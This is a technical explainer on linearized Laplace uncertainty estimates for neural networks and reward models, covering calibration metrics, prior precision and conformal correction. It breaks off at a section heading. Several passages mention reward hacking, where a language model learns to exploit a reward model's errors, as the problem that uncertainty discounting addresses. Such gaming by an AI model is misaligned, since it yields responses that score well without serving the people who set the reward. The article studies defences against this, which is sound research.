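# Linearized Uncertainty Estimates for Large Neural Networks and Their Use in AI Alignment

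## What uncertainty estimates are for, and what linearizing a network means

A linearized uncertainty estimate is an error bar on the output of a trained neural network. To compute one, researchers approximate the network near its trained weights with a simpler model that is linear in those weights. Unlike large neural networks, linear models have exact formulas for the uncertainty of their predictions. The approach grew out of the Bayesian treatment of neural networks that David MacKay and Radford Neal developed in the 1990s (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*). Researchers now apply it to language models with billions of weights, partly for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend.

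Much alignment work depends on reward models. A reward model is a network that developers train on human comparisons so that it gives higher scores to the responses people prefer. They then train a language model to earn high scores. Suppose a reward model gives one response to a prompt a score of 2 and another response a score of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption about such comparisons, the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

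p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r the reward. A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, whether the training data held thousands of similar comparisons or none. Error bars on the rewards help distinguish these cases. If each reward is accurate to within 0.2, the difference lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and the probability between 65% and 80%. With errors of up to 1.5 in each reward, the probability could be anywhere from 12% to 98%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods on reward models, computes its bounds on preferences this way, using the smallest and largest plausible differences.

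The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and the comparisons alone cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. Several reward models could make the same prediction for every comparison and still appear to disagree widely about individual rewards. For this reason, *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps rewards near zero when it trains such groups of models.

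### Four uses and their demands

Alignment researchers want error bars for four purposes: letting a system abstain, choosing which comparisons people should label, discounting rewards that the reward model is unsure of, and flagging anomalous inputs. Some of these need only a correct ranking, with larger error bars where the model is more likely to be wrong. Others need a correct width, so that when the stated error is 0.2, the actual error is typically about 0.2. Error bars also need to behave correctly far from the training data, which is harder to check.

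A system that abstains declines to answer, or passes the question to a person, when its uncertainty is high. If staff can review only 5% of cases, the system just has to rank cases well enough to find the most doubtful 5%. If the operator wants answers only where the chance of error is below 1%, the width of the uncertainty estimates has to be right too. Another way to decide when to abstain is to train a model to report its own confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that do this using the model's internal states. It lists "unknown unknowns" as a problem for future work. These are cases, often on unfamiliar data, where the internal states do not reflect the model's ignorance. Linearized estimates are attractive partly because they use the training data and the network's derivatives rather than a model's report about itself.

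Human labels are expensive, so developers want to label the comparisons that would improve the reward model most. Only the order of the uncertainty estimates matters for this choice, so multiplying every error bar by ten would select the same pairs. But the order has to reflect how much the model could still learn from each pair. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that selecting examples by total uncertainty wastes labelling effort on inputs that are noisy however much data one collects.

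Discounting addresses reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. One remedy is to replace each reward r with a lower confidence bound, r − βu, where u is the estimated standard deviation and β is a chosen multiple. The size of u can change which response scores higher. Suppose one response has reward 5 and uncertainty 1, and another has reward 4 and uncertainty 0.2. With β = 1, the bounds are 4.0 and 3.8, so the first response scores higher. If both uncertainties double, the bounds become 3.0 and 3.6, and the second scores higher. A developer can change β to correct uncertainties that are all off by the same factor, but no single β corrects estimates that are too small for one kind of response and too large for another. Training also pushes the language model towards responses unlike those that people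 compared to train the reward model, so the uncertainty estimates have to grow for those unfamiliar responses.

An anomaly flag marks inputs unlike anything in the training data so that a person or another system can look at them. The uncertainty estimate only needs to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but the ranking has to be reliable even where the training data provides the least information. Good error bars on ordinary questions are only weak evidence that it will be.

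### Too little data, or people who disagree

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as noise in the labels. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, distinguishes them using a hypothetical observer who knows the true probability of every label. This observer has no epistemic uncertainty, even about an input that could have several labels.

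Suppose people are evenly split between two poems written for the same prompt, one rhymed and one in free verse. A reward model with ample data on poetry should output 50%, and a hundred more labels will not change that. A reward model that has never seen poetry might also output 50%, but a hundred labels could change its output a great deal. Because the probability is the same in both cases, a developer needs an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty to decide which labels are worth paying for.

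The Bradley-Terry model separates epistemic uncertainty from noise fairly cleanly. *RewardUQ* explains that, in the model's usual form, the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, and only the human's choice is random. An error bar on the reward is then purely epistemic. Some researchers let the reward itself vary at random, which reintroduces noise into the reward and flattens the sigmoid towards one half.

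*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi et al., 2025) shows that the variance of a linear model's prediction is a constant, due to noise, plus an epistemic term, due to uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. Ten times the data therefore cuts the epistemic standard deviation by a factor of about three but does not change the noise. Classical theory does not guarantee this rate for networks with more weights than the data can determine.

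Which uncertainty counts as noise and which could be reduced by more data depends on what the model can observe. *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and recording who made each comparison might do so for preferences. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the deployment setting reduces the uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind removes it. Similarly, if a reward model is trained on ratings from people who cannot tell whether a piece of code works, running the code once may settle the question even if a thousand more ratings would not.

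### From a network to a straight line

A neural network computes its output from an input and many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. A language model's raw outputs are logits, one score for each possible next word or word fragment, and another function turns them into probabilities. A reward model has a single raw output, the reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards as a logit.

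Developers usually create a reward model by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing language model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this requires by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has almost 17 million entries, while the two matrices added by a rank-8 LoRA have about 65,500 in total. LoRA also makes uncertainty easier to estimate, because a method that treats only the added matrices as uncertain has far fewer weights to track.

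Linearization is easiest to see in a network with one weight, such as f(x; w) = (wx)², which multiplies its input x by the weight w and squares the result. If training ends at w = 3, then for the input x = 1 the output is 9 and its derivative with respect to the weight is 6. Near the trained weight, the output is therefore close to the line 9 + 6(w − 3). At w = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the network gives 9.61. At w = 4 the line gives 15 and the network gives 16. At w = 0 the line gives −9 and the network gives 0, so the approximation is poor far from the trained weight.

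For x = 2, the output is 36 and the derivative is 24, so the line is steeper. The replacement model is a straight line in w for every input, but its output still curves as x changes. In the same way, linearizing a network makes its output linear in the weights but keeps its nonlinear dependence on the input.

The general formula has the same shape. Write w* for the trained weights and w for any weights nearby:

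f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

This is the first-order Taylor approximation of the network in its weights, and the right-hand side is the linearized network. J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights for the input x. It has one row per output and one column per weight, so for a reward model with one output and four billion weights, it is a single row of four billion numbers.

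Now suppose the data leave the weight in the toy network uncertain, and a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1 describes that uncertainty. At x = 1 the linearized output is 9 plus six times the weight's deviation from 3, so it is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.6. At x = 2 the standard deviation is 2.4. With many weights, the linearized output is a constant plus a sum of weight deviations, each multiplied by its own derivative. If the weights are jointly Gaussian, the outputs are therefore Gaussian too, and their variance follows from the Jacobian and the covariance of the weights. Without linearization, one has to sample by drawing many sets of weights, running the network with each and examining the predictions, as described in *laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library for these methods.

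The Gaussian is over logits or rewards. To get a probability, we have to average over it, which pulls the result towards 50%. For example, a reward difference of exactly 1 gives a 73% preference, but a difference with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 gives about 65%.

The Gaussian over the weights usually comes from the Laplace approximation, which uses a separate Taylor expansion of the training loss. The approximation centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the inverse curvature of the regularized loss, so the Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the result as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution. The Gaussian leaves out quite different weights that might fit the data equally well.

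The linear approximation also has limits. If the standard deviation of the toy weight were 1 instead of 0.1, the linearized output at x = 1 would be negative about 7% of the time, even though a square can't be negative. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cautions that the approximation can be poor for inputs far from the training data. These inputs are the most important ones for flagging anomalies, and they are also important for discounting rewards.

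Several families of methods use this linearization. Laplace methods combine the Jacobian with the curvature of the loss. Neural tangent kernel methods measure the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their Jacobians. Last-layer methods treat only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The raw output is already linear in those weights, so the Taylor formula is exact, but these methods ignore uncertainty about the rest of the network.

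### Measuring ranking and width

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated reward model gives a response an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer it about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A low ECE does not make a model useful, since a model that always outputs 50% has an ECE of zero on a test set that contains every pair in both orders.

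It is harder for a model to score well on negative log-likelihood by giving vague answers. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.11 when p is 90%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 4.6 when p is 1%. Needlessly vague answers therefore raise the average, and confident mistakes can raise it much more.

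AUROC measures only how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The positive cases are wrong answers in abstention and anomalous inputs in anomaly detection.

Uncertainty estimates can have a perfect AUROC even when their widths are badly wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions, seven correctly with a stated confidence of 99% and three incorrectly with a stated confidence of 95%. Every wrong answer has a lower confidence than every right one, so the AUROC is 1, and an operator who discards the three least confident answers removes all the errors. But the average stated confidence is about 98% and the accuracy is only 70%, so an operator who trusts the stated confidences and accepts anything above 90% accepts all three errors. A uniform error of scale is easy to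 correct with some validation data, but a poor ranking is harder to fix because rescaling doesn't change the order.

Researchers usually compare linearized estimates with other methods on these measures. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random seeds and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. Dropout sampling runs one network many times, with randomly chosen units switched off each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the estimate. Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by one number, which developers fit on validation data to correct overconfidence.

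### What alignment researchers ask of uncertainty

The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes several open problems about uncertainty. One, from AISI's *Learning Theory*, is to find methods that let an AI system abstain on unsafe or low-confidence items while its overseer still learns as much as possible. The methods must also bound total regret, which is the shortfall against the best available choices. These aims conflict because a system that skips hard cases also removes its responses to them from training.

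The same agenda includes the question of when a learned reward model is calibrated to a true reward that nobody observes directly. AISI asks whether researchers who cannot recover the true reward exactly can at least find a conservative envelope, meaning lower and upper bounds tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. A confidence bound from a linearized network resembles such an envelope but offers less, because it depends on a Gaussian around one set of weights and its calibration is measured as an average over a test set. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* poses the related problem of estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to find by random sampling. A failure that occurs once in ten million inputs will almost certainly be absent from a test of ten thousand, so the test's calibration scores won't reflect it.

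Reward models also learn the mistakes of the people who label their data. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* distinguishes label error, which arises because raters cannot see or check everything, from the reward model's generalization error. Linearized error bars address generalization error, so if raters consistently approve code with a hidden flaw, more ratings of the same kind will narrow the error bar around the wrong reward.

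## Computing a variance and setting the width of the bounds

Computing an error bar for a trained network takes five steps:

1. Train the network to weights w* by minimizing its loss plus a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖². These are the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision λ.
2. For each training example xₙ, compute the Jacobian J(xₙ) and the curvature Λₙ of the loss with respect to the network's output.
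3. Combine these into the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, G = Σ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ).
4. Add the prior precision to get the total curvature, H = G + λI, and invert it.
5. For a new input x, compute the variance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ. Its square root is the standard deviation of the output.

The inverse curvature is a covariance because the training loss is a negative log-probability. At w* the gradient is zero, so nearby the loss is approximately L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). The probability of the weights is proportional to e^(−loss), so it is approximately a Gaussian centred on w* with covariance H⁻¹. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this calculation is done after ordinary training, so it works even on a network that someone else trained and published. For large networks H has far too many entries to store, so practical methods either approximate it or restrict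 it to some of the weights.

The factor Λ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error with noise variance s², Λ is 1/s². For the Bradley-Terry loss on a comparison, Λ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability. This reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2, where the predicted preference is evenly split.

### A reward head with three features

The arithmetic is simplest for a reward model made of a frozen language model and a linear head. The language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of features z, and the head computes the reward r = θᵀz, where θ is a list of trainable weights. The Jacobian of the reward with respect to θ is z. Training uses comparisons between two responses, so H uses the difference between their features, Δ = z⁺ − z⁻, in place of the Jacobian.

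Suppose there are three features and the prior precision is 1. In 99 of the training comparisons, the two responses differ only in feature 1, by one unit. In the other three, they differ only in feature 2, also by one unit. No comparison involves feature 3. If every comparison counts fully, with Λ = 1, then G has 99, 3 and 0 on its diagonal and H has 100, 4 and 1. For a new pair that differs by one unit in a single feature, the reward margin has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1 for feature 1, 1/√4 = 0.5 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3.

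Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% preference. If the pair differs in feature 1, the two-sigma bounds (the prediction plus or minus two standard deviations) run from 0.4 to 0.8. They exclude zero, so we can be fairly sure which response people prefer. If the pair differs in feature 2, the bounds run from −0.4 to 1.6. They include zero, so people might well prefer the other response.

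Feature 3's standard deviation comes entirely from the prior. If the developer had chosen a prior precision of 0.1 instead of 1, feature 3's standard deviation would be 3.16, while feature 1's would hardly change.

Bounding the margin between two rewards directly can also give a much narrower range than bounding each reward separately. Suppose two responses are both in a language that no rater has seen, so that each has one unit of feature 3, and they differ by one unit in feature 1. Each reward has a standard deviation of about 1, but the margin has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because the unknown effect of the language is the same for both responses and cancels. For a predicted margin of 0.6, separate bounds on each reward, as in *RewardUQ*, give a range from about −3.4 to 4.6, while two-sigma bounds on the margin run from 0.4 to 0.8.

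### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix fits a linearized network

The exact curvature of a network's loss has two parts. For one example with a single output f and loss ℓ, the second derivative with respect to the weights is

Jᵀ Λ J + (∂ℓ/∂f) ∇²f

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only Jᵀ Λ J. In a linearized network ∇²f is zero, because a linear function has no curvature. The linearized network also has the same output and the same Jacobian as the original at w*, so J and Λ don't change. The Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore exactly the Hessian, or second-derivative matrix, of the linearized network's loss at w*.

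The missing term can make the exact curvature negative, as the one-weight network f = (wx)² shows. At w = 3 and x = 1, the output is 9, its first derivative with respect to w is 6 and its second derivative is 2. With the squared-error loss ½(y − f)², the Gauss-Newton curvature is 6² = 36 for any target y. The exact curvature is 36 − 2(y − 9), which is 34 for a target of 10 and −6 for a target of 30. A curvature of −6 would imply a negative variance. The Gauss-Newton curvature can't be negative under squared error or cross-entropy, because Λ is never negative for those losses.

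Under squared error with Gaussian noise, the linearized network's loss is quadratic, so the Gaussian over its weights is exact. The Gaussian is still an approximation under the Bradley-Terry loss, because the curvature is exact at w* but changes as the weights move away.

Researchers used to justify dropping the second term by assuming that the network fits its training data almost perfectly, which would make ∂ℓ/∂f close to zero. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) objects that such a fit is unrealistic and would indicate overfitting. It argues that using the Gauss-Newton matrix amounts to replacing the network with its linearization, so predictions should also come from the linearized network.

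In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a trained network classified 80.9% of test images correctly. When the researchers drew weights from the Gaussian and ran the original network with them, accuracy fell to 21.7%. With the same Gaussian and the linearized network, it was 81.4%. A two-weight classifier in the same paper shows why. Only positive slopes fit the data, but the Gaussian is symmetric and also gives some probability to negative slopes, which make the original network reverse its predictions. The linearized network instead extends the behaviour it has near the trained weights.

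Better accuracy did not come with better calibration in that test. The ECE was 0.084 for the linearized network and 0.066 for the ordinary trained network. It was 0.017 for a version that kept all the correlations between weights but used only 3,200 training images to compute its uncertainty.

### The same variance from a Gaussian process

That version used a different route to the variance. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. Before training, each weight has variance 1/λ, so the linearized network's outputs at x and x′ have covariance

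k(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ / λ

This is the neural tangent kernel divided by the prior precision. After training on N examples, the variance at x is

k(x, x) − k_x (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ k_xᵀ

where K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training examples, k_x contains those between x and each training example, and Λ is now a diagonal matrix of the individual factors. A standard identity for matrix inverses shows that this equals J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ.

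The reward head gives the same numbers as before. A new pair that differs in feature 1 has a kernel value of 1 with itself and with each of the 99 similar comparisons. The formula subtracts 99/100 from 1, which leaves a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For feature 2, it subtracts 3/4, which leaves a variance of 0.25. A pair that differs in feature 3 has a kernel value of zero with every training comparison, so the variance stays at 1.

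The two formulas require different amounts of computation, because the original inverts a matrix with a row for every weight and the kernel version inverts one with a row for every training example. The kernel version also makes it easier to see when an error bar will be large. Every prediction starts with its prior variance, and training examples reduce it to the extent that their Jacobians resemble the new input's. An unfamiliar input therefore gets a large error bar only if its Jacobian is also unfamiliar. If the frozen language model gives a strange new pair of responses the same feature difference as the 99 familiar comparisons, the pair's margin gets the same standard deviation of 0.1.

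### From MacKay to current software

In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay derived error bars for the weights and outputs of small networks. In *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), he extended the approach to classifiers and argued for averaging their outputs over the Gaussian distribution of the weights.

According to Immer and colleagues, MacKay used the full Hessian but also suggested an approximation close to Gauss-Newton, which other researchers applied to regression networks in 1997. Around 2018, curvature approximations that needed less computation made the Laplace approach feasible for modern networks. The predictions were often worse than those of the original trained network, so researchers shrank the covariance to compensate. In 2019 two groups found that linearized predictions worked well for regression.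 Immer and colleagues extended the idea to classification and explained why the earlier predictions had been poor.

Daxberger and colleagues then released a software library for the machine learning framework PyTorch. By default, it treats only the last layer as uncertain, uses a compressed Gauss-Newton matrix and sets the prior precision from the training data. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, this default had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared and the same accuracy as the trained network.

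### A shortcut that narrows the bounds

The reward-head example gave every comparison a weight of 1. The exact Hessian weights each one by p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If the trained model predicts margins near zero, the diagonal of H becomes 25.75, 1.75 and 1, and the standard deviations become 0.197, 0.756 and 1.

| Feature | Comparisons | Unweighted, precision 1 | Unweighted, precision 0.1 | Weighted by 1/4, precision 1 |
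|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 3.162 | 1.000 |

Some reward models, including the linear head in *RewardUQ*, leave the factor out to save computation. The factor depends on θ, so the exact method has to recompute the sum over all comparisons each time θ changes. Without the factor, a new comparison adds one term to the existing sum.

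Leaving out the factor makes the bounds too narrow, by an amount that depends on how much data there is. In the example, the bounds are about half the correct width for feature 1 and two-thirds for feature 2, while those for feature 3 are unaffected. This error can change a decision. For a pair that differs in feature 1, with a predicted margin of 0.3, the two-sigma bounds exclude zero with the shortcut but include it with the exact Hessian.

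When the margins are all near zero, a developer can correct the shortcut's error completely through ordinary tuning of the prior precision and the width. Using a prior precision of 4 in the unweighted formula and then doubling every standard deviation gives exactly 0.197, 0.756 and 1.

It can't do so when margins vary. If people agree strongly about feature 1, so that the model predicts a margin of 3 (a 95% preference), the factor is 0.045 and the exact standard deviation is 0.43, more than four times the shortcut's value. The exact bounds are wider because it is hard to tell a margin of 2.5 from one of 3.5 with only 99 labels, since the two imply similar preferences of 92% and 97%.

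### Prior precision

The table also shows that the prior precision mainly affects features with little or no data. A large network may have a great many weight directions that the data constrain little or not at all, and the variance for an unfamiliar input depends heavily on them. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) describes this sensitivity to the prior as a drawback of linearized Laplace methods.

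The penalty on large weights in the training settings implies a prior precision, but the conversion depends on the number of examples, N. Training software usually averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so a prior precision of λ corresponds to a penalty setting of λ/N, as Immer and colleagues explain. With 100,000 comparisons, a penalty setting of 0.00001 implies a prior precision of 1. If the developer collects a million comparisons and keeps the same setting, the implied precision rises to 10. The standard deviation for feature 3 then falls from 1 to 0.32, even if none of the new comparisons involve feature 3.

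### Marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, also known as the model evidence, is the probability that a model gives to its training data before it has learned from them, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. Choosing the prior precision that maximizes it requires no validation data. Under the Laplace approximation, and with w* held fixed, its logarithm depends on λ as follows:

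−½ [ λ‖w*‖² + log det(G/λ + I) ] + constant

The term λ‖w*‖² penalizes a prior that is too narrow for the weights the network learned, while the determinant penalizes one that is too wide, because it spreads its probability over many weights that fit the data badly. MacKay compared this trade-off to Occam's razor.

In the reward-head example, suppose the fitted weights are 0.6, 0.6 and 0. With the unweighted G, the marginal likelihood is highest at a prior precision of about 2.2, which gives feature 3 a standard deviation of 0.68. If the fitted weights were ten times larger, the best precision would be about 0.028 and the standard deviation about 6. Feature 3 contributes nothing to either term in the formula, so its error bar depends on the assumption that its weight is probably similar in size to the weights on features 1 and 2. That assumption may be reasonable for one more ordinary feature,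 but it is harder to defend for a feature that appears only when a language model has found a way to exploit the reward model.

Experiments support the method on familiar data. In *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020), the marginal likelihood of a small classifier was highest at a prior precision of 0.13, in line with its performance on test data. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that curvature approximations requiring little computation are good enough to choose between larger models. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) also favours Gauss-Newton approximations because the full Hessian requires too much computation.

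The formula assumes that w* minimizes the regularized loss. Antorán and colleagues show that this assumption fails in modern networks for two reasons. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, often when performance on validation data stops improving. Many networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size.

If a normalization layer follows a group of weights, multiplying those weights by ten has no effect on the output. Shrinking the weights then always lowers the penalty on large weights, so the regularized loss has no minimum. The final size of the weights depends on incidental settings such as the learning rate and the batch size.

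That arbitrary size still affects the error bars. Suppose one such weight has a Jacobian entry of 1, a data curvature of 3 and a prior precision of 1, so that it contributes a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5. If the weight becomes ten times larger, its Jacobian entry falls to 0.1 and its data curvature to 0.03. Its contribution then falls to about 0.1, even though the network's predictions have not changed. Lowering the prior precision to 0.01 would restore the original contribution, but other weights may share that precision, and 1 may be the right value for them.

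Antorán and colleagues propose two repairs:

- **Use the linearized network's own minimum.** They keep the Jacobians from the trained network but find the weights that minimize the linearized network's loss. This loss always has a minimum, and it is much easier to find than the original network's. They put those weights into the marginal likelihood formula, choose a new prior precision, and repeat until neither changes.
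- **Give each normalized group of weights its own prior precision.** Each precision can then adjust to the arbitrary size of its group. The researchers prove that, together with the first repair, this makes the error bars independent of that size.

One test of the repairs used a 23-million-weight image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Every version made the same central predictions, so only the variances could change the negative log-likelihood. With one shared prior precision, the original method scored 0.57. Using the linearized network's minimum reduced this to 0.19, and a simpler form of the linear model reduced it to 0.11. Separate precisions helped an image reconstruction network considerably, but they made only a modest difference for classifiers with normalization layers and made one classifier without normalization layers worse. The gap between the original and repaired error bars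 grew with longer training.

A linear reward head on a frozen language model avoids both problems if the developer trains it until the loss stops falling, because the head is already linear and its regularized loss has a single minimum. But maximizing even a correct marginal likelihood only finds the prior precision that best explains the training data. It doesn't guarantee that 95% bounds contain the truth 95% of the time, and it doesn't account for changes in the inputs after training.

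### Tuning on validation data

Developers can also try several prior precisions and keep the one that gives the best predictions on validation data. Immer and colleagues did this in their experiments, scoring the predictions by negative log-likelihood. This approach measures prediction quality more directly than the marginal likelihood does, but it takes more computation because each candidate requires a matrix inversion and a new set of predictions.

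*laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) compares tuning directly on negative log-likelihood with tuning on the marginal likelihood, using a small network that learned a sine wave from noisy samples. Across four curvature approximations and two search procedures, each approach gave the better score for linearized predictions in four of the eight comparisons. For the full curvature matrix, the best result came from tuning the assumed noise level along with the prior precision, which cut the negative log-likelihood from 1.44 to 0.51. One toy problem can't settle which approach is better, but it shows that a badly chosen noise level can make the prior precision look wrong.

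Preference data provide a weak signal for this kind of tuning. For a margin with mean m and standard deviation s, a common approximation to the average preference probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

With a margin of 0.6, the predicted probability is 62% if the standard deviation is 1 and 57% if it is 3.16. If people actually prefer the response 65% of the time, the average negative log-likelihood is 0.649 with the smaller standard deviation and 0.662 with the larger. Tripling the error bar changes the score by only 0.013, so it takes many comparisons to detect the difference. If no comparisons in the validation set involve feature 3, the score doesn't depend on that feature's error bar.

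Developers can add unfamiliar inputs to the validation set, an option Daxberger and colleagues list. The chosen width then suits the kinds of unfamiliar input the developers thought to include, but it may suit ordinary inputs less well. Daxberger and colleagues compared their default with a variant selected for its performance on distorted images. The variant was the best calibrated of all the methods on such images, but slightly worse than the default on normal ones.

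In the same study, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on images from other datasets was 76% with no uncertainty estimate, 69% with the default and 56% with the variant. The AUROC for telling these images from CIFAR-10 images was nearly the same in all three cases, at 92.1%, 92.2% and 92.4% respectively. Changing the width made the model less overconfident here but barely improved its ability to detect unfamiliar images.

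### A free multiplier

The simplest way to set the width of the bounds r ± βu is to choose the multiplier β. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean r and standard deviation u, bounds with β = 2 contain it about 95% of the time. In practice, developers often choose whatever value of β works best in their application, and the bounds then have no stated probability of containing the reward.

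Doubling the multiplier β doubles the width for all three features in the example. Reducing the prior precision from 1 to 0.1 triples the width for feature 3 but leaves the width for feature 1 almost unchanged. If the bounds are too narrow for familiar comparisons, a developer should increase β, because changing the prior precision would hardly help. If the bounds are too narrow only for unfamiliar responses, the developer should lower the prior precision.

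A value of β that works on validation data can fail when the data change, because the ratio between actual errors and estimated standard deviations may change too. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly warn that corrections such as temperature scaling, which improve calibration on familiar data, can leave a model confidently wrong on shifted data.

### Conformal correction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the multiplier that comes with a guarantee. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to linearized networks that predict a number. In the simplest form of conformal prediction, a developer sets aside some labelled examples for calibration and trains on the rest. For each calibration example, the developer divides the size of the error by the model's estimated standard deviation.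 With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the multiplier is the 90th smallest of these ratios. If that ratio is 2.3, each new interval is the prediction plus or minus 2.3 standard deviations.

At least 90% of such intervals contain the true value if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. This guarantee holds even if the Gaussian is a poor approximation or the prior precision is badly chosen. Poor standard deviations only make the intervals wider than necessary or more reliable for some inputs than for others.

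Uncorrected Laplace intervals can be wrong in either direction, as Tailor and colleagues found:

- On a protein dataset with 45,730 examples, intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 85.4% of the time. After conformal correction, the figure was 89.8% and the intervals were about a third wider on average.
- On a dataset of Facebook posts, the 90% intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time. Conformal correction brought this down to 90.0% and made the intervals about a quarter as wide.
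- With a 99% target, the uncorrected intervals fell short on all six datasets that the researchers compared in detail, with coverage between 93.9% and 98.7%.

The shortfalls at 99% matter for safety, because they suggest that large errors are more common than the Gaussian implies.

Setting aside calibration data leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using all the data for both training and calibration. For each new input, it adds the input to the training set with each possible label in turn, retrains the model, and keeps the label if its error is not unusually large compared with the errors on the other examples. Retraining a neural network so many times is impossible in practice, but for a linearized network a formula gives the result. If h is the variance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ for a loss with unit noise, adding the example moves the prediction a fraction h/(1 + h)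 of the way to the new label.

This fraction also helps interpret the variance. In a regression problem with the same H and these three features, one more label would move the prediction 1% of the way toward that label for feature 1, 20% for feature 2 and 50% for feature 3.

The shortcut produced narrower intervals than the simplest conformal method on small datasets. On one with 768 examples, its intervals had an average width of 1.46 at the 90% target, compared with 1.94 for the simplest method. But a linearized network only approximates the effect of retraining, so the guarantee no longer holds. Coverage on the protein data was 87.5%. Tailor and colleagues restored the guarantee with a version that sets aside calibration data again.

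Conformal guarantees apply to the average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of inputs are ordinary questions and 10% are about medicine. If the intervals contain the true value for 95% of the ordinary questions and 45% of the medical ones, overall coverage is 90%. This satisfies a 90% guarantee, even though the intervals for medical questions miss the true value 55% of the time.

Nobody observes the true reward that a reward model estimates. The calibration set contains people's choices instead, so a conformal method can guarantee coverage only of choices, not of the reward itself. If people prefer one response 65% of the time, a prediction that must be right 90% of the time usually has to include both outcomes, however much data the model is trained on. The prediction therefore reflects disagreement between people as well as the model's uncertainty.

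Exchangeability is also likely to fail during alignment training, because the language model's responses move away from those in the calibration set. Developers can collect new labels and recalibrate, but the guarantee then covers the version of the language model that produced the newly labeled responses, and further training can invalidate it again.

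## Choosing which weights to linearize

The variance formula uses the inverse of the total curvature H, which has a row and a column for every uncertain weight. For a language model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. The kernel version of the formula avoids this matrix but needs every training example's Jacobian. For the same model and 100,000 comparisons, those Jacobians contain 7 × 10¹⁴ numbers.

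Developers can therefore treat most of the weights as known, approximate the curvature, or draw samples without computing a covariance. They can also combine these three approaches.

### The last layer alone

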